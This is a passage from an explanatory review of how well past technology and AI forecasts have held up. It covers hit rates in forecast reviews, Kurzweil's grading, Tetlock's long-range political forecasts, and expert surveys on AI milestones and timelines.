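| 33 years | Albright | 100, technology | Panel of eight | About 45% |
| Various | Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Wise | Under half |

There is little evidence about ten-year forecasts in particular. Mullins had only 47, so chance alone could have moved the hit rate anywhere between about 22% and 48%. Kott and Perconti mention one other source, a forecasting project called TechCast, which predicts when 30% of people in industrialised countries will have adopted a technology. According to the project's own checks, its ten-year forecasts are typically off by one to three years. That would be a very good record for adoption forecasts, but the checks seem to rely on experts' opinions about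 when a technology reached 30%.

### How the rules affect the score

Mullins found almost the same hit rate at ten years as at more than twenty, probably largely because the 30% rule allows a larger error for a longer horizon. A ten-year forecast can be three years out and still succeed, while one of Kahn and Wiener's 33-year forecasts can be ten years out. Similar hit rates therefore mean that errors grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, much as they do for trend forecasts over long periods. The rule is also very strict for short horizons, since a one-year forecast has to be right to within four months. This may be why the forecasts of one to five years that Fye and colleagues checked did no better than those of six to ten.

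Under the same rule, a forecast fails if the technology arrives too early. If someone in 1990 predicted a device for 2000 and shops were selling it by 1995, the forecast counts as wrong. This makes sense for a company deciding when to build a factory, but a reader who only wants to know whether the device will exist by 2000 would call the forecast correct.

Kott and Perconti used a much more generous rule. A technology counted if it existed by 2020 in any developed country, whether on sale, in experimental use or as a prototype that had passed its tests. They wanted to score the technology separately from the politics, because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it. Their 76% is for forecasts of capability, with no penalty for early arrival, so it doesn't contradict the 14% that Fye and colleagues found for long horizons.

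They also gave partial credit, so the success rate depends on how true a forecast must be to count. If it must be more than half true, 59 of the 81 pass, or 73%. If half true is enough, 66 pass, or 81%. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. That measure would count a weapon nobody has managed to build as a success as long as researchers were making progress on it, so it is hardly a hit rate. On the other hand, they published in 2018, so a few of the technologies their judges marked as missing still had two years to appear.

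Some of the 81 forecasts contradict each other because they come from several authors. One is that no ground vehicle or aircraft will carry laser weapons, while another is that a laser on a combat aircraft will be able to destroy other aircraft. Two forecasts about electromagnetic guns contradict each other in the same way. At most one forecast in each pair can be right. Both pairs belong to a group of nine forecasts about weapons fired at visible targets, so at most seven of the nine could have been fully correct. This group had the lowest average, 0.50, partly because of these contradictions.

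A review's success rate can depend as much on which documents it covers as on how it scores them. Mullins found that 37% of long-range technology forecasts succeeded, compared with 14% in the earlier review by the same consultancy under the same scoring rule. Open Philanthropy had picked the documents for the later review partly for their analytical rigour, but their success rates still varied widely. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts were right, while in a 1964 RAND study that used the Delphi method, only about one in six were.

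This variation also makes it hard to compare forecasting methods. Mullins reports a hit rate of 48% for extrapolating measured trends and 16% for asking experts, and the statistical tests favour trends. But all the forecasts in the expert category came from the RAND study, while the trend forecasts came from three documents, with hit rates of 68%, 43% and 20%. If Open Philanthropy had chosen a different expert study, the gap might have been much smaller. Fye and colleagues found that, in their sample, the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when.

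Mullins's 35% leaves out 326 forecasts whose outcomes the team could not confidently establish in the time available. The hit rate would be 20% if all of those failed and 63% if they all succeeded. Neither extreme is likely, but forecasts that are easy to check may come true at a different rate from the rest, for instance because they concern things that governments already measure.

### Which forecasts did better

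In three of the reviews, forecasts about computing did unusually well. Albright's panel judged about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication to be correct, but no more than 50% in any other field. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for sensors, communications and other information technology, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour. Fye and colleagues found better results for computers and for autonomous or robotic technologies, but said they couldn't tell why from their data.

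Albright suggests that computing was easier to predict because its trends were already visible in 1967 and then continued for decades. This is plausible, though a forecaster in 1967 could not have known the trends would last. The chip companies that forecast clock speeds in 2001 also had a long, steady trend to work from, but their forecasts were wrong within ten years. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the difference are "far from obvious".

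Forecasts about what a technology will do to society have a worse record than forecasts about the technology. Wise found this for the period from 1890 to 1940, and Arb's results for the three writers fit the same pattern. Arb separated predictions that were purely about what technology could do from those that also involved the economy or culture:

| Writer | Technology only | Technology with economy or culture |
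|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 73% (11 of 15) | 32% (12 of 37) |
| Clarke | 51% (85 of 167) | 40% (44 of 110) |
| Heinlein | 41% (14 of 34) | 19% (5 of 26) |

Some of these numbers are small, but the difference is in the same direction for all three men. One of Asimov's successes was his 1964 prediction that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. He could describe what the screen would do without predicting how many people would own one or how it would change their lives. Most people who ask about the technology of 2036 also want to know those two things.

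### Kurzweil's scores

Kurzweil's success rate depends heavily on who grades his predictions. He claims that 86% of them were right. Of the 147 he graded, he counts 115 as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning they were only a year or two late. Without those 12, the figure would be 78%.

An article that repeated the 86% figure cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. A programmer who checked that list found that 7% of the predictions were accurate. The two figures don't cover exactly the same predictions, so differences in grading can't account for the whole gap. But Kurzweil certainly graded generously, for example when he judged his prediction about computers in clothing and jewellery.

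Volunteers assessed the forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) in 2013 and again in 2020, and Karnofsky summarises their results. They rated about as many of the forecasts for 2009 "true" or "weakly true" as "false" or "weakly false". This hit rate of about half is much lower than Kurzweil's own figure and much higher than the programmer's. It is also the only result in this group for forecasts made exactly ten years ahead.

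The same book's forecasts for 2019 did much worse. The volunteers rated 52% of them simply false, and false or weakly false ratings outnumbered true or weakly true ones by almost three to one. The longer horizon and the bolder claims probably both lowered the score. Kurzweil expected progress to accelerate, so he predicted much larger changes for the second decade than for the first. The drop therefore doesn't show that doubling the horizon halves a forecaster's hit rate.

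Graders also have to decide how to score a forecast that comes true late. Kurzweil's date for wrist computers was roughly six years too early, but the forecast might still have been useful to a reader who wanted to know where technology was heading. There has to be some limit on lateness, though. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016 he expected this by 2029. The predicted date had moved back 18 years in 15 years, and at that rate it would never arrive.

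Graders with no stake in the result face the same difficulty. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb first marked this as correct, apparently because autopilots exist, then changed the verdict to ambiguous after a reader argued that the prediction was wrong. Changes like this can affect the totals a lot. Asimov's hit rate is 44% if ambiguous predictions are excluded, 35% if they all count as misses and 56% if they all count as hits.

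### What the hit rates leave out

Vague wording, one of Muehlhauser's reasons for distrusting old hit rates, can also make it unclear when a forecast came true. The 1964 RAND study predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Computer networks grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

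Even precise forecasts can be difficult to check. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Mullins's team found two sources for the real number, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted people from the age of 15. Forecasters also could not have guessed which countries would disappear, and several of the forecasts Mullins examined were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union in years when neither existed any longer.

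A more serious problem is that a hit rate doesn't show how easy the forecasts were. The programmer who scored Kurzweil at 7% scored the economist Bryan Caplan at 100%, mostly for conservative predictions and for betting against other people's unlikely claims. Caplan's record is good evidence that he recognises a bad bet, but he wasn't trying to predict what people would invent.

To measure how difficult forecasts were, a reviewer needs a baseline, which is the score someone could have got without special effort or knowledge. Muehlhauser suggests polling educated people when the forecasts are made, or assuming the existing trend will continue. For some questions, a reviewer can also calculate the expected score from random guessing. If a country's borders can expand, shrink or stay the same, a random guess will be right a third of the time.

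Kott and Perconti mention a 1981 study whose participants considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen by 2011 and nine would not. They were right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the result was probably not luck, though an informed person might have found several of the questions easy.

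Random guessing is harder to define for Kahn and Wiener's forecast of human hibernation, because it wasn't a choice between two equally likely outcomes and they could have listed thousands of other inventions. Mullins reports that every forecasting method did better than an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser isn't convinced by the model of guessing in either of the consultancy's reviews. Without a better model, nobody can say whether a hit rate of 35% is good.

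Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters were trying very hard to be accurate, because most had no reason to think anyone would check. Even where one method clearly did better than another, the reviewers usually can't tell why. The people who used trends also worked in different organisations, on different subjects and in different years from those who consulted experts. A randomised experiment would solve this, but it would take at least ten years to produce a result.

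All of these figures leave out technologies that nobody predicted, such as smartphones, which were missing from the 2004 survey. Kott and Perconti call this a "far more profound limitation" than their difficulties with vague wording. A military planner who correctly predicts nine enemy weapons but misses a tenth could still lose the war despite a hit rate of 100%, because the rate covers only the predictions that were made.

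### Were Kahn and Wiener overconfident?

Unlike most older forecasters, Kahn and Wiener gave some indication of how confident they were. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each of their 100 innovations, and that they themselves would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates.

Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that this sentence has two possible meanings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen, or they may have agreed only that 90–95 of them were quite likely, with a probability of perhaps 65–90% each. Muehlhauser resolves the ambiguity using another list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener described these as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17%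 and 83%. If these innovations were less likely than the main hundred, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the hundred a probability above 83%.

About 45 of them happened, but even on the milder interpretation, Kahn and Wiener should have expected about 60 or more. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a difficult general-knowledge question are typically right 70–80% of the time. Kahn and Wiener's best defence is probably that they denied making predictions at all, although Muehlhauser found hundreds of statements in the book that read most naturally as predictions.

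Karnofsky takes a milder view of the two men because people generally get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right and present them with far too much confidence. He suspects the overconfidence is partly because few people used to state probabilities, and those who admitted they were unsure got little credit for it.

Muehlhauser criticises the probabilities and Karnofsky defends the list, so their readings are compatible. The list's value depends on how many of 100 equally striking inventions a well-read person in 1967 would have predicted correctly, and nobody asked such a person at the time.

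Cutting every probability in half is also not enough. A reader who gave each of the hundred forecasts a 45% chance would have been about right on average, but much too doubtful about computers and communication, where 80% came true, and too trusting about some other fields. To avoid these errors, the reader would have needed to know in advance which fields had less reliable forecasts.

### Examples chosen afterwards

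Most arguments about long-range forecasting cite a few examples rather than hit rates. Muehlhauser observes that people who think such forecasting is possible list a few old forecasts that now look brilliant, while people who think it is impossible list a few that failed badly. Both groups can always find examples because there are thousands of old forecasts to choose from. If only one in a hundred came true by luck, someone with 5,000 forecasts would still have 50 successes to cite.

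In 1964, Asimov made a set of predictions for the year 2014. According to Kott and Perconti, journalists widely praised them as highly accurate when the year arrived, but didn't count the successes and failures. Asimov predicted phones with screens for reading documents, which seems accurate, but also vehicles that hover a foot or two above the ground. Arb counted 23 right and 29 wrong across all of Asimov's long-range predictions.

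Karnofsky tried to avoid this kind of selection by choosing writers who were famous for something else. This was sensible, but it may not remove the problem entirely. Novelists whose imagined futures soon looked ridiculous may have lost their readers, so those who are still famous could be better forecasters than average. The bias may also run the other way, because all three men were paid to entertain and cautious predictions are rarely entertaining.

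Hindsight bias makes selection harder to notice. In the 1970s the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, along with several possible outcomes. He told some groups which outcome had occurred, but gave each of these groups a different one. He then asked how likely each outcome would have seemed to someone who didn't know the result. People gave a higher probability to the outcome they had been told was real, even when it was false.

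In another experiment, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events during President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. After the visits, the students tried to recall their estimates. They tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had for events they believed had happened. People therefore can't reliably check their own foresight from memory, so forecasts are only useful as evidence if someone wrote them down.

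Reviewers are open to the same bias. Arb's scorers already knew what had happened when they rated the difficulty of each prediction from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for something prescient with no trend behind it. Hindsight would tend to make correct predictions look easy and wrong ones look far-fetched, which would lower the hit rate among predictions rated as difficult. Heinlein's hit rate on those was only 1 in 18 once the ambiguous case is included. But hindsight bias can't easily explain the results for Clarke, who got 14 of his 24 clearly resolved difficult predictions right, a higher share than for his predictions as a whole, or for Asimov, who got 10 of 21.

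### Forecasts with probabilities attached

Since the late 2000s, websites have collected large numbers of forecasts with stated probabilities, but few of these forecasts look ten years ahead. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, analysed 47,548 forecasts from one such site, PredictionBook, and only 1,369 of them looked more than five years ahead.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 90% to an event scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. On PredictionBook, the average score was 0.162 for forecasts of less than a year and 0.140 for those of more than five years. The long-range questions were probably easier, since people were surely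 not better at predicting the distant future.

When people on PredictionBook forecast further ahead, events happened less often than they had predicted. Rethink Priorities found the same tendency on Metaculus, another forecasting site. Most PredictionBook questions asked whether something new would happen, and people may be reluctant to give a low probability to something that sounds plausible when there are years left for it to happen. Inexperienced users did particularly badly. When users with fewer than five forecasts gave an event an 80–90% chance, it happened only 50–60% of the time.

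The closest thing to a proper test of forecasts ten or more years ahead comes from politics. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

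Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple baselines. One was to predict no change every time. The other was to give every country the true base rate for the period, such as 12% for going nuclear within 25 years. Nobody could have known this number in advance, so it is a fairly demanding standard. The average Brier scores were:

| Question and horizon | Always "no change" | True base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
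|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

At ten years, experts and non-experts both beat the two baselines on each subject. On nuclear weapons, experts gave an average probability of 62% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 4% to those that did not. Non-experts gave 44% and 6%. When experts gave a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

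Experts on secession and territorial disputes did no better than other people at forecasting changes to borders, even though expertise had helped with nuclear weapons and the same researchers asked both sets of questions in the same way. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast with the forecast horizon for borders as for nuclear weapons.

People also seemed to underestimate how quickly risk adds up. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, over ten years and 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. Most forecasters raised their probabilities for the longer horizons by less than this, and the nuclear experts came closest. The formula applies only if the risk stays constant, so a different answer isn't always a mistake.

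Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the study's samples were small, that people spent about a minute on each country, and that the scale went up in steps of 10%, so a forecaster who thought the chance was 3% had to round it to zero. They deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a better chance of doing well, and describe the result as coming from "easy questions in a placid period of history". *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which analyses the same kind of forecasts, attributes the strong results to a mixture of easy questions and unusually gifted forecasters.

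The number of forecasts also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, declared themselves nuclear powers, and India and Pakistan did so within weeks of each other in 1998. The experts' advantage depends heavily on recognising those three. One expert named all three in 1997 and gave the reasons, so this was probably more than luck, but three cases are too few to establish how well such experts would do in general.

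These forecasts are also only indirectly about technology. The atomic bomb was 43 years old when Tetlock first asked his questions, so the experts had to judge which governments would decide to build one, rather than whether anyone could. That is closer to an adoption forecast with very few potential adopters.

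## How forecasts about AI have turned out

Tetlock's experts could learn whether they were right about India on the day it announced its nuclear tests. Most older forecasts about AI are harder to check because they are about human-level AI, which people define differently and which, by most definitions, still doesn't exist. Narrower forecasts, such as when a machine would win at poker or write a good school essay, are easier to check. The largest set of these dates from 2016, so its ten-year forecasts can now be checked.

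### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. In 95 of them, the forecaster gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

The predicted dates varied widely, with gaps of fifty years between experts. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 predictions (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 covered a similar range of time horizons. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts showed no sign of knowing more than anyone else about when human-level AI would arrive.

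They could compare only the dates people gave, though, not how accurate those dates were, and they acknowledge that the experts may still turn out to be closer to the truth. The failed predictions are also a skewed sample, because a prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had already passed. That excludes, for example, a 1970 prediction that human-level AI was 60 years away.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that AI researchers expect human-level AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

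Armstrong and Sotala explain the wide disagreement by saying that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right. Someone who predicted in 1965 that human-level AI would arrive in 1990 had to wait 25 years to learn from the result. The two also say that people can often predict how long hard work will take, but not when somebody will have a new idea. Many forecasters expected AI to arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, but didn't show that this would be enough without new ideas.

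### What the early optimists said

The most famous failures come from the field's first two decades. In a separate review of old AI forecasts, based on the original sources, Muehlhauser (2016) put the peak of optimism between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems in science in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

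Some of the quotations are less embarrassing in context. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough manual work and in jobs that involve dealing with others face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article has other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

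A 1972 survey is a better guide to what ordinary researchers thought. Of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. If human-level AI did not exist by 2022, the largest group was right, though its answer was also the safest because it had no upper limit.

Muehlhauser thinks people often misremember the AI boom of the early 1980s too. Companies were excited about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem such as configuring a computer order. Few researchers were forecasting human-level AI, and a search for published forecasts from 1971 to 1992 found only three by individuals. At a panel in 1984, senior researchers used the phrase "AI winter" to warn colleagues what would happen if they promised too much. On his account, experts were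 seriously over-optimistic about human-level AI once, and many learned from it.

Muehlhauser also doubts that collections of forecasts represent the whole field. About 70% of the 65 individual forecasts in one collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. A preference for dates about twenty years away may therefore reflect which forecasters were easy to find more than what experts in general believed.

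### The survey of 2016

Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking everyone in a defined group. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), they contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. Those who replied were similar in seniority and country of origin to a sample of those who didn't, though researchers with strong views about AI may still have been more likely to take part.

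The questions covered 32 narrow tasks, several occupations and high-level machine intelligence, which Grace and colleagues defined as unaided machines that "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". At least 24 researchers considered each narrow task. According to the full wording in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), a task was "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in under a year, so the forecasts were about capability, whether or not a laboratory chose to use it.

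Half of the researchers named the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others estimated its chance of being feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two methods often gave different answers, though they should have matched. For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the median answer in the first group was a 50% chance within ten years, compared with 27.5% in the second.

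Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves from both groups, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The table shows some of these dates. Outcomes up to early 2023 mostly follow Levermore (2023), in which a researcher at Rethink Priorities graded all 32 tasks. "Not shown" means that apparently nobody has publicly demonstrated the task as the survey worded it.

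| What AI would do | Even chance by | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | Not shown |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | Met in 2019, against professionals |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from a video of the screen | 2022 | Not shown |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | Not shown |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | Met by early 2023 |
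| Translate like a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | Probably met |
| Write Python code for simple algorithms | 2024 | Met by early 2023 |
| Do telephone banking as well as a person | 2024 | Ambiguous |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | Not shown |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high marks | 2026 | Probably met |
| Drive a truck better and more cheaply than a person | 2027 | Ambiguous, date not reached |
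| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | Met on speed |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not shown |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Met in 2025, outside the contest |
| Find and prove publishable theorems routinely and without help | 2059 | Ambiguous |

The biggest surprise is the Putnam competition, an exam for North American undergraduates on which most entrants solve very few problems. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems. The best human score that year was 90. The model did not sit the exam under contest conditions and used a great deal of computing power, but it still did what researchers had been asked to forecast, about 25 years before their median date. Researchers who answered by naming years had given this only a 10% chance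 of happening by 2031.

Grace (2017) listed four tasks that researchers didn't expect AI to do within ten years under either form of the question. Besides the Putnam, these were writing a bestseller, proving publishable theorems and translating a newly discovered language from a single text in two languages. AI systems have now proved some new theorems. It is less clear whether any system does this "routinely and autonomously" and also chooses what to prove, as the survey requires.

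The essay milestone is easier to judge, although Levermore marked it as not yet met in February 2023. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4 and said the model had earned the top grade on an advanced American high-school history exam that includes essays. The survey also required the essay to pass plagiarism detectors. In 2016 these looked for copied text, which a language model's essay usually doesn't contain. Some schools now also use software that tries to detect AI writing, so the verdict may depend on whether the scorer includes it.

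The standard for translation was a person fluent in both languages but not trained as a translator. Language models probably meet it for most kinds of text in widely used languages, though not for a difficult novel. Telephone banking is harder to score because the system has to handle unusual requests without annoying customers more than human staff do. Testing that would require comparing the system with human staff on the same calls.

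Truck driving was one of the occupations in the survey, so for the forecast to come true, machines must do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. In 2025 the company Aurora began carrying freight in Texas with nobody in the driver's seat, but within weeks it put an observer back in that seat at the truck manufacturer's request. Driving on a few chosen motorways is only part of the job, and outsiders know little about what it costs. The median forecast date is still a year away, but it looks more likely to prove too early than too late.

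### Right about the number, less so about the tasks

Levermore graded the researchers' forecasts against results from February 2023, about a third of the way through the twenty years that many of the questions covered. A task counted as feasible up to a year before anyone did it, so he used the forecasts for a year earlier, five and a half years after the survey. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the 32 tasks to be feasible by then. He judged that ten were, with a range of seven to 15 because several of the verdicts were debatable.

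The researchers' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Levermore also scored altered versions of their forecasts. The score would have been about 0.27 if every date had been one and a half times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been two-thirds as far away. Both scores are worse than 0.21, so the researchers had judged the overall speed of progress fairly well.

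They did less well at telling the tasks apart. Ten successes out of 32 is 31%, and someone who gave every task a 31% chance would also have scored

0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21

This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known the 31% in advance. Levermore's method also counted against the researchers, since he rounded most probabilities down. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he used 10% as their forecast for five and a half years. Even so, the researchers' knowledge of particular tasks doesn't seem to have helped them much. It did help a little, since randomly swapping their dates between tasks gave a worse score of 0.31.

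The researchers had given AI at least an even chance of achieving eight tasks by this point, and it had achieved four. The four it had not achieved were StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes and folding laundry. It had also achieved six of the 24 tasks they considered less likely, including transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

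The researchers thought Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, was the easiest of the 32 tasks and gave it a 90% chance within six years. They answered a few weeks after DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players, when games were at the centre of AI research. The leading laboratories then put most of their effort into language models. One of them could perhaps have built an Angry Birds champion within a year if it had tried, in which case the forecast would have been right by its own definition, but Levermore could only grade what laboratories had made public.

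The grades for games depend on the wording too. Levermore marked the task of outperforming professional testers on all Atari games as not met, although DeepMind had reported in 2020 that its Agent57 system beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual test set. The right grade depends on whether "all Atari games" means those 57 or every game made for the console.

By mid-2026 the ten years had passed. The researchers had given 20 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being met by then, and eight of the 20 are among those Levermore counted as met by 2023. Adding translation and essay writing brings the total to ten. A few others are arguable, such as reading text aloud like a voice actor and recognising a new kind of object after seeing one picture. A calibrated forecaster would have expected somewhat more than ten successes, because some tasks had probabilities well above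 50%. The total is therefore close to the forecast, though language tasks met early made up for games and robotics tasks that were late.

### The date for high-level machine intelligence

Nobody can yet check the predicted date for high-level machine intelligence, but AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times, and the results show how researchers have revised their predictions. The last column shows answers from the researchers it asked when machines would be able to do every occupation.

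| Survey | Even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Years away | Even chance that all occupations can be automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013. The experts gave an even chance that a machine would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by around 2040 to 2050. Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition in 2016, which may be why they got a later date despite several years of rapid progress.

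Researchers' expectations then barely changed for six years. A 2019 survey by a different team, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), gave a date of 2060. Among respondents who had also taken part in 2016, the combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could easily have been chance. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the results are hard to compare because the 2019 team changed many of the questions, including the definition.

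The 2022 survey used almost the same questions as the 2016 survey, and its forecast date was 2060. In the 2023 survey, the date was 2047. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that many narrower milestones also moved substantially earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that time. Revising a forecast after surprising news is reasonable, but a 13-year change in one year suggests that the researchers surveyed in 2022 had badly underestimated what was about to happen.

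The most recent survey moved the even-chance date to 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. That is back in Müller and Bostrom's range, though under a stricter definition. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers responded in December 2024, so their answers don't reflect the progress of 2025 and 2026. The response rate was 10%. The organisers also think that staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented among the 1,580 respondents, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts looked for participants.

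The last column of the table is a reason not to take these dates too literally. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. Researchers should expect all occupations to be automatable no later than high-level machine intelligence, but in the latest survey they expected it 56 years later. In 2016, AI Impacts found an even larger inconsistency over a shorter period. When asked directly, the median researcher gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within 20 years. Those who first considered several specific jobs gave full automation a 0.01% chance in the same period.

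In 2016, researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, while those with degrees from North America expected it in 74. Neither seniority nor number of citations predicted a researcher's answer. Changes between surveys that used the same wording are probably more informative than any single forecast date. Since 2022, the forecast dates for both tasks and occupations have moved earlier.

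In the 2016 forecast, the researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. That was the most likely result whether the right probability was 10% or 1%, so it is little evidence that the researchers were well calibrated.

### Tournaments with shorter horizons

Forecasts over shorter periods can be checked sooner, and forecasters in tournaments usually state probabilities. Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus with 111 questions about AI progress over periods ranging from six months to more than four years. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. Javier Prieto, who analysed them for Open Philanthropy in 2023, found that the forecasters had tended to underestimate AI systems' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They had overestimated growth in computing power and research output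 and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. With so few questions of each kind, the results were only weak evidence of a pattern.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, found much larger errors in a tournament it ran in 2022. The participants included 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 80 experts on AI and other risks. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. The superforecasters' median date was 2035 and the experts' was 2030. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported that their systems had solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal.

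The institute scored the tournament in 2025. Superforecasters had given a gold medal by that year a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it 8.6%. Three other questions concerned benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for experts. Both groups had expected slower progress than occurred, but the experts' forecasts were closer.

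The four mistakes are not independent, though, because larger language models, and training that taught them to work through problems step by step, improved all of the scores. Someone who missed that development would have been wrong on every question. The institute also found that the experts were only about as accurate as the other group across the tournament's questions on all subjects.

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, that asked when artificial general intelligence would exist, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree it exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast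 was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

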